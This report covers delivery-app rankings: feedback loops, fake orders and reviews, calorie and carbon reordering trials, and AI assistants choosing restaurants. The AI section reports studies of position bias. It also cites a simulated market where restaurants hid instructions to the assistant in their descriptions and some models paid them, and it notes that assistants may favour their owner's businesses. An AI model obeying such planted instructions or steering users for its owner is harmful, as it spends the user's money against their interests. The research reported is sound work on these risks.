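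Weng, Mauro and colleagues (2026), in *Recommendation Feedback Loops Shape Urban Income Segregation and Venue Visitation*, added limits on how many customers a venue can serve. They simulated food trips by 4,000 to 8,000 residents in each of four American metropolitan areas, using schedules from real phone-location data. On each trip, the system suggested up to 20 venues within reach that still had room. Over about three simulated years, it retrained every week on the previous four months of visits.

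By the end of the simulation, 21% to 71% of the venues that residents had originally visited received no simulated visits, depending on the city and the recommendation method. When the system was trained only once, 5% to 30% received none. Retraining accounted for 55–75% of the loss, which is the clearest estimate of how much the feedback loop adds. A venue that went four months without a visit dropped out of the training data, and the system stopped recommending it.

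The table shows the results for Boston. Accuracy, from 0 to 1, measures how well each method predicted real visits before the simulation began. Segregation is 0 if a person's time at venues is divided equally among four income groups and 1 if they meet only one group. The observed segregation was 0.291.

| Method of recommendation | Accuracy | Venues without visits | Income segregation |
|---|---|---|---|
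| The person's own most-visited venues | 0.322 | 45.8% | 0.353 |
| Venues that share visitors with the person's usual ones | 0.308 | 21.0% | 0.283 |
| Venues visited by people with similar habits | 0.271 | 61.8% | 0.225 |
| Venues that people in general go to next | 0.066 | 47.1% | 0.182 |

A platform that chose by accuracy alone would pick the first method, which keeps sending people back to the same places. The second method is only slightly less accurate and leaves fewer than half as many venues unvisited. The third makes people's choices more alike, so it mixes income groups but concentrates visits on fewer venues. Across the four areas, neighbourhoods that already had few visits lost the most.

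The figures don't forecast closures. The main simulations assume that everyone follows the list on every food trip, and the simulated residents are a small sample of each city, so a venue that none of them visits could still have real customers. The simulation also leaves out paid promotion, bonuses for new merchants and corrections for position, all of which real platforms use. The loss from retraining would presumably be smaller if people often ignored the list, as regular customers of a delivery app can.

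Weng and colleagues also tested a simple remedy that blends the system's score for each venue with a bonus for having had few recent visitors. Suppose a crowded restaurant scores 0.9 and gets no bonus, while a quiet one scores 0.7 and gets the full bonus of 1. If the bonus has a 35% weight, the crowded restaurant's new score is 0.65 × 0.9, or about 0.59, and the quiet one's is 0.65 × 0.7 + 0.35, or about 0.81. In Boston, this kind of re-ranking cut the number of venues without visits by 54–75% while reducing accuracy by less than 15%.

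Adjusting the list to each person's existing taste for less popular venues had far less effect, because such venues made up little of anyone's history. The successful remedy would fail the accuracy test, which measures how well a system predicts where people went before, not whether it keeps other restaurants in business.

### Fake orders and fake reviews

The feedback loop gives merchants a reason to fake the data the ranking depends on. A merchant can pay people to place orders, then refund their money and send no food. These fake orders may raise its position, and the higher position then brings real orders that help keep it there, so the merchant may need to cheat only briefly.

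New restaurants gain the most from fake orders. Suppose a platform starts with the same guess as in the MOHR example, one order in 20 impressions, and gives it the same weight as 20 real impressions. A new restaurant with 3 orders from 100 impressions has an estimated conversion rate of 3.3%. Ten fake orders, each from one extra impression, raise the estimate to 10.8%. The same ten orders would raise the estimate for an established restaurant with 600 orders from 10,000 impressions only from 6.0% to 6.1%. If each fake order is for £10 and the platform charges 20% commission, the ten orders cost the new restaurant £20 in commission plus whatever it pays the fake customers.

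Correcting for position doesn't solve the problem of fake orders and could make it worse. The corrected model gives more credit for an order from a position that few people look at, because such an order suggests a keen customer. Someone paid to scroll down and order from a restaurant in fortieth place earns it the same extra credit.

Fake reviews work in a similar way. Twenty fake five-star reviews raise the average rating of a restaurant with 40 reviews from 4.2 to 4.5, but they barely change a 4.2 average based on 1,000 reviews. Ratings in Huang's data averaged 4.6 out of 5 and varied little, so a few tenths of a star can move a restaurant past many others. Customers also see the rating on screen, so it can attract them even if the ranking model doesn't use it.

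*The Role of Sales Information in Online Consumer Search* (2020), a University of Chicago dissertation, describes how showing past sales makes popular products more attractive to later customers. It also raises the concern that some sellers, particularly one that also runs the marketplace, can influence how popular their products appear in the short term.

Fake reviews alone can put a business at the top of a ranking. In 2017, the journalist Oobah Butler used reviews written by friends to make The Shed at Dulwich, a restaurant that didn't exist, the top-rated restaurant in London on TripAdvisor. A delivery app that accepts reviews only from paying customers is harder to fool this way, because each fake review also requires a fake order.

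Fake reviews are hard to count because successful ones look genuine. In *Fake It Till You Make It*, Luca and Zervas (2016) used reviews that the restaurant guide Yelp had filtered out as suspicious, about 16% of restaurant reviews in Boston. Some of these were probably honest, and Yelp must have missed some fakes. Restaurants with few reviews or recent bad ones were more likely to have suspicious favourable reviews, and chains were less likely to. This matches the arithmetic above, since a restaurant with few or bad reviews gains the most from each fake. It also means that honest independent restaurants compete most directly with the merchants that have the strongest reasons to cheat.

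### Rankings built on visits

A platform can instead rank merchants by behaviour that is harder to fake than a review. In September 2025, the Chinese map app Gaode, owned by Alibaba, launched a ranking of restaurants and other venues that draws on where its users navigate and which places they return to. To fake a visit, someone has to travel to the restaurant or use a phone that reports a false location.

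How well such a ranking resists cheating depends on what counts as a visit. If requesting directions counts, a merchant could pay people to do it from home. An arrival is harder to fake, and repeat visits over several months by accounts with otherwise ordinary movements are harder still. Requiring such a history makes cheating more expensive, but a good new restaurant then takes longer to be recognized. A merchant can also attract real visits with temporary discounts, which location checks would not detect.

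Genuine visit data also have gaps. They leave out delivery-only kitchens, which customers don't visit. People rarely need directions to the noodle shop downstairs, so a ranking based on navigation can undercount neighbourhood restaurants and favour places that attract visitors from far away. Location data may not show which of several restaurants in a shopping centre someone entered, or whether they liked the food. Repeat visits are a better sign of satisfaction, though people also return to a mediocre canteen because it is next to the office.

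Better evidence of visits does not remove the feedback loop either. If people go to a restaurant because it ranks high, their real visits still help keep it there. The system simulated by Weng and colleagues learned only from visits, none of them faked, and at least a fifth of venues still lost all their simulated customers. A ranking built on visits therefore needs the same remedies as one built on orders, such as adjusting for position in the list and regularly showing merchants that have had little exposure.

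## What the order of restaurants and dishes does to what people eat

Researchers have tested the effect of ranked lists on diet more directly than on any other everyday decision. They can change the order of options on the screen and compare the calories in people's baskets to see whether their meals change. Most of these tests used imitation delivery apps, which researchers can rearrange freely. Only a few used apps where people spend their own money.

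### Lower-calorie options first

In *The impact of altering restaurant and menu option position on food selected*, Bianchi, Luick and colleagues (2023) asked 9,003 British users of delivery apps to choose a meal for themselves on Take a BITe, an imitation app. It had 21 restaurants and 570 items, each in three portion sizes, and the average main course contained 840 kcal and cost £8.60. A control group saw the restaurants in random order, and the dishes in random order within each category, such as starters or mains. Four other groups saw the same restaurants and dishes at the same prices, but in a different order.

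The control group's baskets contained 1,382 kcal on average. The table shows how the other groups differed.

| What came first | Change in calories | Spending |
|---|---|---|
| Dishes with the fewest calories | −88 kcal (6%) | Lower |
| Restaurants whose main courses had the fewest calories on average | −161 kcal (12%) | Lower |
| Both | −209 kcal (15%) | Lower |
| Restaurants and dishes with the fewest calories per pound spent | −117 kcal (8%) | Higher |

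All four reductions were statistically significant, and the largest had a 95% confidence interval of 168 to 248 kcal. Sorting the restaurants had almost twice the effect of sorting the dishes, probably because the choice of restaurant limits which dishes people can choose.

People who chose lighter meals also spent less, which would reduce the income of a platform that earns commission. Bianchi and colleagues therefore tried the order in the last row, which divides calories by price and puts the lowest results first. Suppose a 600 kcal soup costs £6 and a 900 kcal steak costs £12. The soup has 100 kcal per pound and the steak has 75, so the steak comes first even though it has more calories. This order raised spending and still cut calories, but the calorie reduction was only a little more than half as large as when dishes were sorted by calories alone. The order also had more effect on people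 of higher socioeconomic position than on those in the middle, perhaps because they could more easily imagine paying for the dishes at the top.

Sorting also reduced calories more on phones than on computers, probably because a phone shows fewer restaurants at once. The difference was 199 kcal when only the restaurants were sorted and 139 kcal when both restaurants and dishes were. The effect on frequent users is less clear, because Bianchi and colleagues report it as larger in their results but smaller in their discussion.

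Participants neither paid for nor received the food they chose, which made it easy to pick a salad. They also had no past orders on the app to return to. Bianchi and colleagues note that earlier studies of food labels and supermarket changes found larger effects in online experiments than in real purchases, though usually in the same direction.

The trial also differed from a real app because its control used a random order. If a platform already lists burgers and pizzas first because they sell well, moving them down would be a bigger change than any in the trial. But if each user's feed starts with their usual places, many users will scroll until they find those places. The 15% reduction could therefore be too low or too high for a real app, but it is more likely to be too high because the trial involved no real money or food.

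### Lower-carbon options first

In *Choice architecture promotes sustainable choices in online food-delivery apps*, Lohmann, Gsottbauer and colleagues (2024) asked 4,008 British participants to choose dinner from nine restaurants on an imitation app, with a budget of £20 each. ("Choice architecture" means how options are arranged and presented.) Each participant had a 1 in 30 chance of receiving the meal and the rest of the money.

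The control group again saw everything in random order. A second group faced a meat tax, which raised the prices of meat items by 10% on average and appeared on the screen beside a red "T". A third saw a carbon label in traffic-light colours on each dish. The fourth saw the restaurants and dishes with the lowest carbon footprint first, with no label or tax.

In the control group, the average order had a footprint equivalent to 2.55 kg of carbon dioxide. Reordering lowered this by 12%, to 2.24 kg. The averages were 2.47 kg with the tax and 2.54 kg with the label, and neither differed significantly from the control. Reordering made people about 6 percentage points less likely to choose a high-carbon main course but no less likely to choose meat, so many presumably switched meats, such as from beef to chicken.

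The reordered list also cut calories by 55 kcal, or 5%, although Lohmann and colleagues had not sorted it by calories. Participants who saw it were slightly more satisfied with their choice than the control group, with an average rating of 3.88 out of 5. They gave this rating just after ordering, before eating, so it is evidence that they didn't mind the reordered list, but not that they enjoyed the food more.

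Taxes and labels may still be useful despite the trial's results. A 10% tax adds only £1 to a £10 dish, and participants paid it with money the researchers had given them. Among people who knew more about the carbon footprint of food, the label lowered emissions by 0.53 kg, the tax by 0.41 kg and reordering by 0.39 kg. The label and the clearly marked tax seem to depend on people understanding the aim and caring about it, but only 11% of participants mentioned climate impact as a factor in their choice. Reordering the list can change what people buy even when they aren't thinking about the climate.

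Reordering had more effect on people who finished in under a minute and on those who took part near lunch or dinner time. This suggests that the order matters most when people choose quickly or are hungry. Reordering also had more effect on people with strong self-control over eating, the opposite of what Lohmann and colleagues expected. They suggest the new order made it easier for these people to do what they already intended.

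Just Eat handles about 260 million orders a year in the UK. Lohmann and colleagues estimate that the same reordering there would cut emissions by 78,000 tonnes a year, at a cost of £1.28 to £3.85 per tonne. This cost covers only software work and calculating footprints. As they acknowledge, a platform could also lose income from sponsored listings and from a ranking tuned for profit, and these losses could be far larger.

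### Trials on live apps

A trial on Deliveroo tested reordering with paying customers, but in combination with other changes. Valencia-Torres, Panayotidis and colleagues, in *Leveraging choice architecture to promote healthier online food choices*, worked with Maki & Ramen, a chain of Japanese restaurants, for 24 weeks from June to December 2025. Groups of branches switched to a new menu in stages, and those still waiting served as the comparison. The new menu differed from the old one in three ways:

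- Ramen came with lower-calorie rice noodles unless the customer changed them.
- A prompt offered to swap the broth in some ramen dishes for a miso broth with 650 fewer calories.
- Dishes within categories such as ramen and sashimi appeared in a new order, based on a score that combined health and revenue, as SALIENT Food Trials' *Healthy Choices in Online Delivery Apps* explains.

Calories fell by 47 kcal (5%) per ramen dish and by 82 kcal (4.7%) per order. The fall per order suggests that few customers made up for a lighter ramen by adding other high-calorie items, which the researchers had worried might happen. The restaurants' revenue did not change significantly.

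It is unknown how much of this effect came from the new order. If only one ramen customer in 14 accepted the broth swap, that alone would account for the 47 kcal. The default noodles also lower calories even when customers order the same dish as before. The trial covered a single chain, and customers saw the rearranged menu only after they had chosen the restaurant. In Bianchi and colleagues' experiment, sorting dishes had a smaller effect than sorting restaurants.

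A trial on the Starbucks app did separate the effect of reordering from that of defaults. From May to August 2024, Starbucks and Nesta, a British innovation foundation that also took part in the Deliveroo trial, made healthier drinks, syrups and milks more prominent in the UK app. For core espresso drinks, they also made a naturally sweeter coffee roast the default, which allowed them to use less syrup or sauce. Average calories did not change significantly for drinks that were only repositioned, but fell by 14.5 kcal, or 4.1%, for mochas, which also had the new default. More customers picked sugar-free syrups once these were easier to see, but Nesta suspects that they added them instead of replacing sugary ones. Across all drinks, average calories fell by 1.1 kcal, or 0.6%, according to Nesta's announcement.

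The Starbucks trial is the clearest live evidence on position alone, and it found no effect on calories. But people who buy coffee several times a week usually know what they want, so the result may not apply to someone who opens a delivery app with no restaurant in mind.

Live trials also depend on merchants' cooperation. In *Can behavioural nudges promote reduced-salt dish orders on meal delivery apps?*, Li, Song and colleagues (2025) studied 870,942 orders from 903 restaurants on Ele.me in the summer of 2021. They randomly assigned restaurants to groups, some of which were supposed to add a menu asking customers to choose between regular and reduced salt, with one of the two preselected. Only 131 restaurants kept the right settings throughout, and the other 772 became the control group, so the final comparison was between restaurants that cooperated and restaurants that didn't.

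Customers ordered reduced-salt dishes more often when they were asked about salt, particularly when reduced salt was the default. A health message alone made no significant difference. The two groups of restaurants started out almost equal in size, but only 22 restaurants kept the reduced-salt default, compared with 72 that kept the regular one. Li and colleagues attribute the gap to restaurants' fear of going against their customers' wishes.

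No published trial appears to have changed the order of restaurants on a live home feed and measured the nutritional content of what people then bought. *When the Algorithm Becomes the Dietitian*, a paper on AI and nutrition, calls for randomised experiments on app interfaces that keep menus and prices constant. Platforms could run them, since Wolt and Uber Eats already test new rankings on live users, but they report conversion and sales, not calories. Uber may already have useful data from its shuffled home feeds. With calorie counts for enough of the menus, it could work out how much the order changed what people ate.

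Even a large effect on each order may make little difference to a person's whole diet. The Beijing users described earlier ordered about three times a month, so saving 209 kcal per order would come to about 21 kcal a day, and saving 82 kcal would come to about 8. For someone who orders five times a week, the savings would be about 149 and 59 kcal a day. The trials measured only what people ordered, so these figures assume that people eat everything they order, share none of it and don't eat more later.

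### Whether the effect lasts

In both trials on imitation apps, each person ordered only once. Someone who sees the same list every week may learn to scroll past the salads to the usual burger, as the researchers in both trials acknowledge.

Preiner, Peer and Lotan (2026), in *Beyond one-shot nudges*, studied repeated meal choices but didn't test the order in which dishes were listed. On three consecutive days, 154 adults in Israel chose an imaginary lunch on a mock app. One group saw what proportion of their basket was healthy each time they added or removed an item. Another had a menu in which two-thirds of the main and side dishes were healthy, instead of one-third. A third group had both changes and a fourth had neither. Each lunch was given a health score from 3 to 12.

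All four groups chose healthier lunches on the second day than on the first. On the third day, the control group's average score fell by 13%, while the group with both changes held steady and scored 24% higher than the control. Only that group still differed significantly from the control, and the difference came from side dishes and drinks. By then, the groups' choices of main dish had become similar.

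This is weak evidence that such changes last. Three days is a short time, the groups averaged fewer than 40 people, and the overall test of whether the groups changed differently over time was not significant. People who picked at random would also get healthier lunches from a menu with twice as many healthy dishes.

Much longer trials have taken place in the online canteens that Australian schools use to take lunch orders. Click & Crunch, a programme in New South Wales, combined repositioning with labels, prompts, feedback and incentives. *Long-term Effectiveness of a Multistrategy Behavioral Intervention to Increase the Nutritional Quality* describes a trial that kept these changes in place for 14 to 16.5 months, with 2,207 pupils at 17 schools. *Economic evaluation of the ‘Click & Crunch’ online intervention* calls the programme effective.

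Results from online canteens are mixed overall. The review *School food and nutrition environments in Australian primary schools* covers six randomised trials, of which three found little or no change in purchases of healthy foods and two found significant improvements. One of the two successful trials added vegetables to the recipes. Click & Crunch made several changes at once, so its results can't show whether reordering the items on the screen would keep working alone. A canteen also has a single menu, so these trials didn't test how people would adapt to a new order of restaurants.

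### Fast food within delivery range

The order of a list can only matter among the restaurants that deliver to the user's address, and in some places many of these sell fast food. Zhang and colleagues call such places "cyber food swamps". In the average region of Beijing, fast-food restaurants made up 21% of the restaurants that delivered and 22% of those within walking distance. But delivery gave people about three times as many restaurants to choose from, and it extended the areas with the most fast food. About 28% of the sampled users' orders went to fast-food restaurants.

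Zhang and colleagues analysed 3.86 million orders by 91,879 users who had each ordered at least 20 times. They used a regression to predict whether an order goes to a fast-food restaurant, based mainly on fast food's share of the restaurants available and of the user's orders over the previous six months.

When fast food's share of the available restaurants was ten percentage points higher, the odds of ordering it were 22% higher. Odds are the probability that something happens divided by the probability that it doesn't, so the paper's abstract is wrong to describe this as a 22% rise in probability. A probability of 28% means odds of 0.28/0.72, or 0.39. Raising these by 22% gives odds of 0.47, which is a probability of about 32%. That is a rise of about four percentage points, or 15%.

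Past preference mattered more than availability. When fast food's share of a user's earlier orders was ten percentage points higher, the odds of ordering fast food were 38% higher, which would raise the probability from 28% to 35%. Availability was more strongly linked to the orders of low-income users and people under 25. Among people over 40, a ten-point increase in the share of fast food available was linked to only 7.7% higher odds.

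If people picked restaurants at random, raising fast food's share of the options by ten percentage points would raise its share of orders by ten points. The estimated rise is less than half of that, so people's tastes seem to offset much of the difference between areas. But past orders reflect what was available at the time as well as taste, so the regression may miss part of a slow effect of availability on people's habits. It could also overstate the effect of availability, since fast-food restaurants tend to open where people want fast food.

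To get closer to cause and effect, Zhang and colleagues studied 1,892 users who started ordering from a different part of the city, 11.7 kilometres away on average. They classed an area as high in fast food if fast food made up more than 20% of the available restaurants. They used people who moved between similar areas to predict what the others would have ordered if their options had stayed the same.

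| Type of move | Change in fast food's share of orders, 2018 | Same analysis, 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| To an area with more fast food | +1.6% | +0.2% |
| To an area with less fast food | −7.6% | −9.6% |

Only 208 people made the first kind of move in the 2018 data, and 246 made the second. Zhang and colleagues also give 50% intervals, which should miss the true value about half the time, rather than the usual 95% intervals. The small increases could easily be due to chance. The decreases are more convincing because they are larger and appear in both periods, but people who move may also have a new job, a different income or a better kitchen. The cut-off is also crude, since a move from an area with 19% fast food to one with 21% counts as a change.

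The study's data show which restaurants could deliver to each user, but not which ones appeared on the screen or in what order. If one person's feed began with fried chicken and a neighbour's with vegetable soup, their options would look identical in the data. Zhang and colleagues suggest that platforms could offset the effect of these areas by recommending healthier restaurants. Bianchi and colleagues' results make this plausible, but it can't be tested with the Beijing data.

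### What apps promote and label as healthy

Unlike the Beijing study, audits of delivery apps can record what is on the screen. In *Unhealthy Food at Your Fingertips*, Mahawar, Jia and colleagues (2022) classified 25,877 menu items from 354 popular outlets on Uber Eats in Auckland, New Zealand. Under the Australian dietary guidelines, 73% of the items were "discretionary", meaning food or drink high in saturated fat, sugar, salt or alcohol.

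Many outlets' pages had a section called "most popular" or "picked for you". Discretionary items were nearly twice as likely as other items to appear there (6.9% against 3.7%). They were also more likely to have a photograph (72% against 60%) and to be part of a meal deal.

Uber Eats may choose these items based on sales, which would create another feedback loop. An audit can't show how much of a burger's popularity comes from being in the section. It also can't show what a particular customer would see, because the researchers avoided personalised results by not logging in.

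The pattern also appears outside New Zealand. Gupta, Bennett and Peeters (2026), in *The Public Health Implications of Online Food Delivery Platforms*, cite a Brazilian study that followed promotions on delivery apps for 16 weeks and found that most of the 1,593 promoted items were unhealthy. They also cite a systematic review in which unhealthy items were more likely to be placed at the top of search results. Some of this reflects what customers want. In a British study they also describe, people expected the food on delivery apps to be unhealthy and didn't go there for healthy meals.

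People who want a healthy meal may get little help from the app's labels. In *Healthy or misleading?*, Bennett, Zorbas and colleagues (2026) examined 1,408 outlets in the "healthy" category of a leading platform in Victoria, Australia, using data from late 2022 and early 2023. They rated only 7.5% of these outlets as healthy, 80% as less healthy and 13% as unhealthy. Outlets choose their own category when they join the platform, and 104 of the "healthy" outlets were petrol-station shops.

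The ratings come from experts' scores for 36 types of outlet, not from each outlet's menu, so an unusually good takeaway gets the same score as other takeaways of its type. Bennett and colleagues checked the menus of 166 outlets with a second simple scoring method, and the two methods agreed in over 98% of cases. But they did this in 2026, by which time some menus had probably changed.

Poor labels also make it harder to rank restaurants by healthiness, because a platform has to know which restaurants are healthier before it can put them first. Bianchi and colleagues had calorie figures for every dish on their imitation app, but in the Auckland audit only 20% of menu items had any nutritional information, and nearly all of those were from Subway. If a platform in Victoria had relied on its own "healthy" category, it would have moved more than a hundred petrol-station shops up the list.

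## When an AI assistant chooses from the list

An AI assistant is a language-model program that compares options or places orders on a user's behalf. Someone who asks one for a vegetarian dinner for two, under £30 and by eight o'clock, may never open a delivery app. The platforms still rank their restaurants, but the assistant reads the ranking, and it may respond to a restaurant's position differently from a person.

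### From a request to an order

The assistant turns the request into a query and chooses whether to send it to one delivery platform, several, or a general web search. Each platform leaves out restaurants that can't deliver to the address, ranks the rest and returns the top of the list. The assistant compares the entries, perhaps checks some menus, then gives the user a few suggestions or places the order.

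The platform's ranking influences the choice most by determining which options the assistant sees. If the platform returns ten restaurants at a time and the assistant reads only one page, it can't choose the eleventh, however carefully it compares the first ten. The order of those ten and labels such as "most popular" may also affect the choice.

Using an assistant also tends to replace browsing with searching. An undecided person can browse the home feed, but an assistant usually has to send a query. If it searches without access to the user's account, the platform can't use their past orders to rank the results.

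An assistant may also be biased in its choice of platform. *Source Preference in the Wild* (2026) cites research in which AI agents, choosing among tools that did the same job, favoured certain providers and certain positions in the list. An assistant that treats each delivery app as a tool could send most of its orders to one app for reasons unrelated to the restaurants.

### Assistants that take real orders

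Alibaba has turned its assistant, Qwen, into a way to buy things. In June 2026, it opened the app to outside brands for food orders, travel planning and other everyday services (Li, 2026, *Alibaba opens Qwen to KFC, Luckin Coffee, and airlines*). These companies can run their own branded agents inside Qwen (Wu, 2026, *Qwen opens platform to third-party AI Agents*). By August, the partners came from more than ten sectors. The courier company SF Express, for example, has an agent that can recall a user's address and arrange a delivery from a request in ordinary language (China Economic Review, 2026, *Alibaba opens Qwen to AI agent developers*). In October, Alibaba was preparing Qwen Go, a personal assistant for bookings, shopping and compensation claims (TechNode, 2026, *Alibaba prepares Qwen Go personal AI assistant for claims, bookings and shopping*).

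American companies started offering similar services in 2025. *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (Allouah, Besbes and colleagues, 2025) describes OpenAI's Operator and Google's Project Mariner, which can order groceries and book flights by operating websites. In September 2025, OpenAI also announced a way to buy products inside ChatGPT. Major assistants began to offer hotel search and booking within the chat that year, according to *Whose hotel does the AI recommend?* (Baig, Gillani and Ali, 2026). The paper cites industry data that about 40% of American travellers used generative AI to plan a trip in 2025, but many of them may have booked it themselves.

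Branded agents can bypass the ranked list. If Qwen passes a request for coffee directly to Luckin's agent, no platform ranks the nearby cafés, and which café gets the order depends on which agent Qwen calls. An independent café without an agent can compete only if Qwen also searches a delivery platform.

### Whether assistants favour certain positions

Allouah and colleagues built a mock online shop that displayed eight products in two rows of four. They asked three models to pick one for a typical person, and randomly varied the products' positions, prices, ratings and labels. All three chose more often from the top row, but Claude Sonnet 4 favoured its middle columns, GPT-4.1 the first column and Gemini 2.5 Flash the two on the right. If all eight products were identical, Claude Sonnet 4 would choose the one in the bottom right corner 4.5% of the time and one in the middle of the top row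 about five times as often.

These preferences didn't depend on the page's appearance. When the models received a plain ranked list without images, Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1 favoured the first item and Gemini 2.5 Flash favoured the third. Telling them to ignore position made little difference. But an update to Gemini 2.5 Flash shifted its preference from the bottom row to the top, so a bias measured in one version may not hold in the next.

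The effect was smaller for hotels. Baig and colleagues had twelve models choose from sets of five invented hotels, with position, price, guest rating and other details varied at random. On average, listing a hotel first helped it as much as cutting its price by about $12 a night. Raising the price from $129 to $249 lowered a hotel's chance of being recommended by 30 percentage points, so first place added about three points. One model's preference for first place was roughly ten times the average. The models' explanations for their choices didn't mention position, so a user couldn't detect the bias by asking for one.

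*A Cue's Hidden Price* (2026) suggests that position often works as a tie-breaker. When prices were equal, every model tested nearly always chose the first option. But for models that responded to price, first place was worth at most 3.2% of the price, so a slightly larger discount on another option would cancel it. First place was worth 14% for GPT-4o mini and over 80% for two models that were largely unresponsive to price.

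By contrast, Allouah and colleagues found that for Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1, moving up a row offset roughly a doubling of the price. The difference may come from how easy the options were to compare. In the test behind the 3.2% figure, only price and position mattered, whereas the mock shop sold varied products to a customer with no stated requirements. Choosing dinner is more like the mock shop, so position probably affects the assistant's choice less when the user gives it a budget, a cuisine and a deadline.

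The bias may return when lists are long. *Overwhelmed by Choice* (2026) gave models up to 160 candidate answers, and their choices clustered near the front of the list, most strongly in small models. Reversing the numbers on the options didn't remove the pattern, so it came from the order itself. The tasks didn't involve shopping, but a search for pizza in a large city can return a similarly long list.

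An item's position in a list may influence people more than it influences models. *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (2026) compared models choosing from 48 songs with people in an earlier experiment, and found that position had little effect on most of the models but more on the people. Several of these tests used models that companies have since replaced, such as GPT-4o mini, so the effects may be larger or smaller in current assistants.

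### The first offer received

An assistant that exchanges messages with restaurants may be influenced less by their place in the list than by which one answers first. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025), a study led by Microsoft, simulated a market in which some agents represented customers and others represented Mexican restaurants or building contractors. The customer's agent searched for businesses, asked about prices and details such as parking, received offers and paid for one.

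When three businesses differed only in their place in the search results, GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash chose each about equally often. But the models tested accepted the first offer to arrive 60–100% of the time and, in most cases, almost never accepted the third. Even GPT-4.1, the least biased, accepted the first contractor's offer 60% of the time and the third's 13%.

Taking the first offer does no harm if all the offers are equally good. But it gives restaurants a reason to invest in fast replies instead of better food or lower prices. It also lets the platform's ranking influence the choice again, because an assistant that contacts restaurants from the top of the list down will tend to hear from the top ones first. A simple remedy would be to make the assistant wait for several offers before comparing them.

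More search results did not help either. Bansal and colleagues measured how much customers gained from their purchases after subtracting the price. When the search returned 100 businesses instead of three, this gain fell by 4% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 and 65% with Claude Sonnet 4. GPT-5 ran with minimal reasoning, so it could probably do better with more. Most models contacted only a few businesses however many they saw, so sorting the list well can still be valuable when a program reads it.

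### Platforms competing for an assistant's attention

An assistant that queries several platforms makes them compete for each request. *The User Asks, Platforms Compete* (Hong, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) calls this an agentic recommendation market and simulates one using Amazon reviews of musical instruments, video games and sports goods. Language models played the buyers, the platforms and the assistant, so the results describe how such programs interact, not how people shop.

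Each round began with a real customer's history. Hong and colleagues hid the last product the customer had rated at least four out of five and made it the target. A model then wrote a request that the target would meet. The assistant sent this request to six platforms with different catalogues. Each platform offered one product and explained why it fitted, and the assistant ranked the best three. The simulated buyer then bought one or declined. For comparison, other buyers entered one randomly chosen platform and saw three of its products.

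The target was among the available options in nearly 90% of rounds with the assistant, compared with about 20% without it. Buyers with the assistant bought the target 4.2 to 4.8 times as often as those without it.

Much of this advantage comes from the set-up. Every product belonged to one platform, and each of the other five had a 10% chance of carrying it too. A platform that carried the target product put it forward at least 80% of the time. On average, 1.5 of the six platforms carried it, so a buyer who searched one at random would find it about 0.8 × 1.5/6 = 20% of the time. Querying all six raises this to about 87%. If every platform carried the target, the same 80% rate would let a buyer find it 80% of the time on one platform and almost 100% of the time across all six. The gain for food delivery would therefore be largest where restaurants use only one app, and much smaller where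 most are on all of them.

Adding platforms eventually reduced purchases of the target. Going from six platforms to 24 made it 8 percentage points more likely that at least one offered the target, but lowered purchases of it by 13 points because it had more rivals for the same three places on the shortlist. Lengthening the shortlist from one place to six put the target on it far more often, but raised purchases by only about 2 points because the simulated buyers, like people reading a feed, mostly chose from the top.

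The platforms' explanations had a large effect on which offers ranked first on the shortlist. A third of the platforms stressed evidence and limitations, a third balanced benefits against drawbacks, and a third used confident, one-sided praise without inventing facts. The last group's offers took 73–78% of the first places.

Hong and colleagues then let the assistant keep records of how reliable each platform had been. After a purchase, the system compared the platform's explanation with the simulated buyer's review. A platform lost credit if the buyer noticed a serious fault that it had played down, but not if it had admitted the fault. With these records, the share of first places going to one-sided praise fell to 36–41%, close to the one-third expected by chance. Purchases of the target rose by about 6 percentage points.

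The same remedy might work more slowly for ordering dinner. Each simulated buyer made 100 requests for each type of product, which would take the Beijing delivery users described earlier almost three years. Records shared between users would build up faster, but platforms or merchants could then try to fake them, as they do with reviews.

### Whether merchants can buy an assistant's preference

Buying a sponsored listing may make an assistant more likely to choose a merchant by moving it up the list, although the "Sponsored" label makes that choice less likely. Allouah and colleagues estimated how labels and ratings would change how often each model chose a product that it otherwise chose 10% of the time.

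| Change to the product | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Sponsored" label | 8.9% | 8.0% | 7.9% |
| "Overall Pick" label | 24.3% | 19.9% | 42.6% |
| Rating higher by 0.1 | 15.4% | 20.3% | 16.0% |

They also estimate that if an advertisement moved the product from the bottom row to the top and added a "Sponsored" label, its chance of being chosen would rise from 10% to about 25% with Claude Sonnet 4 and 20% with GPT-4.1, but only to 11% with Gemini 2.5 Flash. Advertising to assistants could therefore be worthwhile or nearly useless, depending on the model. A platform's own endorsement had a much larger effect than the "Sponsored" label, so a platform that can freely decide what to endorse has a new way to steer orders.

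Merchants can also rewrite their descriptions to suit the models. Allouah and colleagues had a model revise the text for one product at a time, without inventing features. This raised the product's share of purchases by 3 to 6 percentage points on average, although three-quarters of the revisions made no significant difference. In Magentic Marketplace, some restaurants falsely claimed awards or hid instructions to the assistant in their descriptions. Claude Sonnet 4.5 resisted almost all of these attempts, but GPT-4o and two smaller models often paid the restaurants that made them.

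An assistant's owner could sell preferential treatment directly or favour its own businesses. *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026) describes an experiment in which people chose an e-book with the help of an AI shopping assistant. The researchers instructed some versions of the assistant to persuade, and afterwards asked participants whether they had noticed any bias. In a 2026 survey of product recommendations, Latent Space, a publication on AI engineering, found that models tended to recommend coding tools made by their own developers, though some OpenAI models recommended a rival's. Alibaba owns both Qwen and the delivery platform Ele.me, so it has a similar reason to send orders to Ele.me even when Meituan is cheaper.

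### More choice or less

The argument for using an assistant is that it can compare dozens of restaurants across three apps in seconds, including the delivery fees that appear only at checkout, and keep reading after a person would get bored. This weakens each platform's control over what its users see. If the assistant searches only one platform and takes the first suitable result, it saves the user time, but that platform's ranking still determines the choice.

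One argument against letting an AI assistant choose is that the user may see only three restaurants, or one, with no list to scroll through. In *Invisible to the Machine*, Pitenin (2026) counted 4,776 cafés, restaurants and bars in two areas of Bali, then asked ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Perplexity 96 questions repeatedly over a week. In 2,208 answers, the assistants never recommended 85.6% of the venues. Among venues with at least 50 ratings, the share was still 72.6%.

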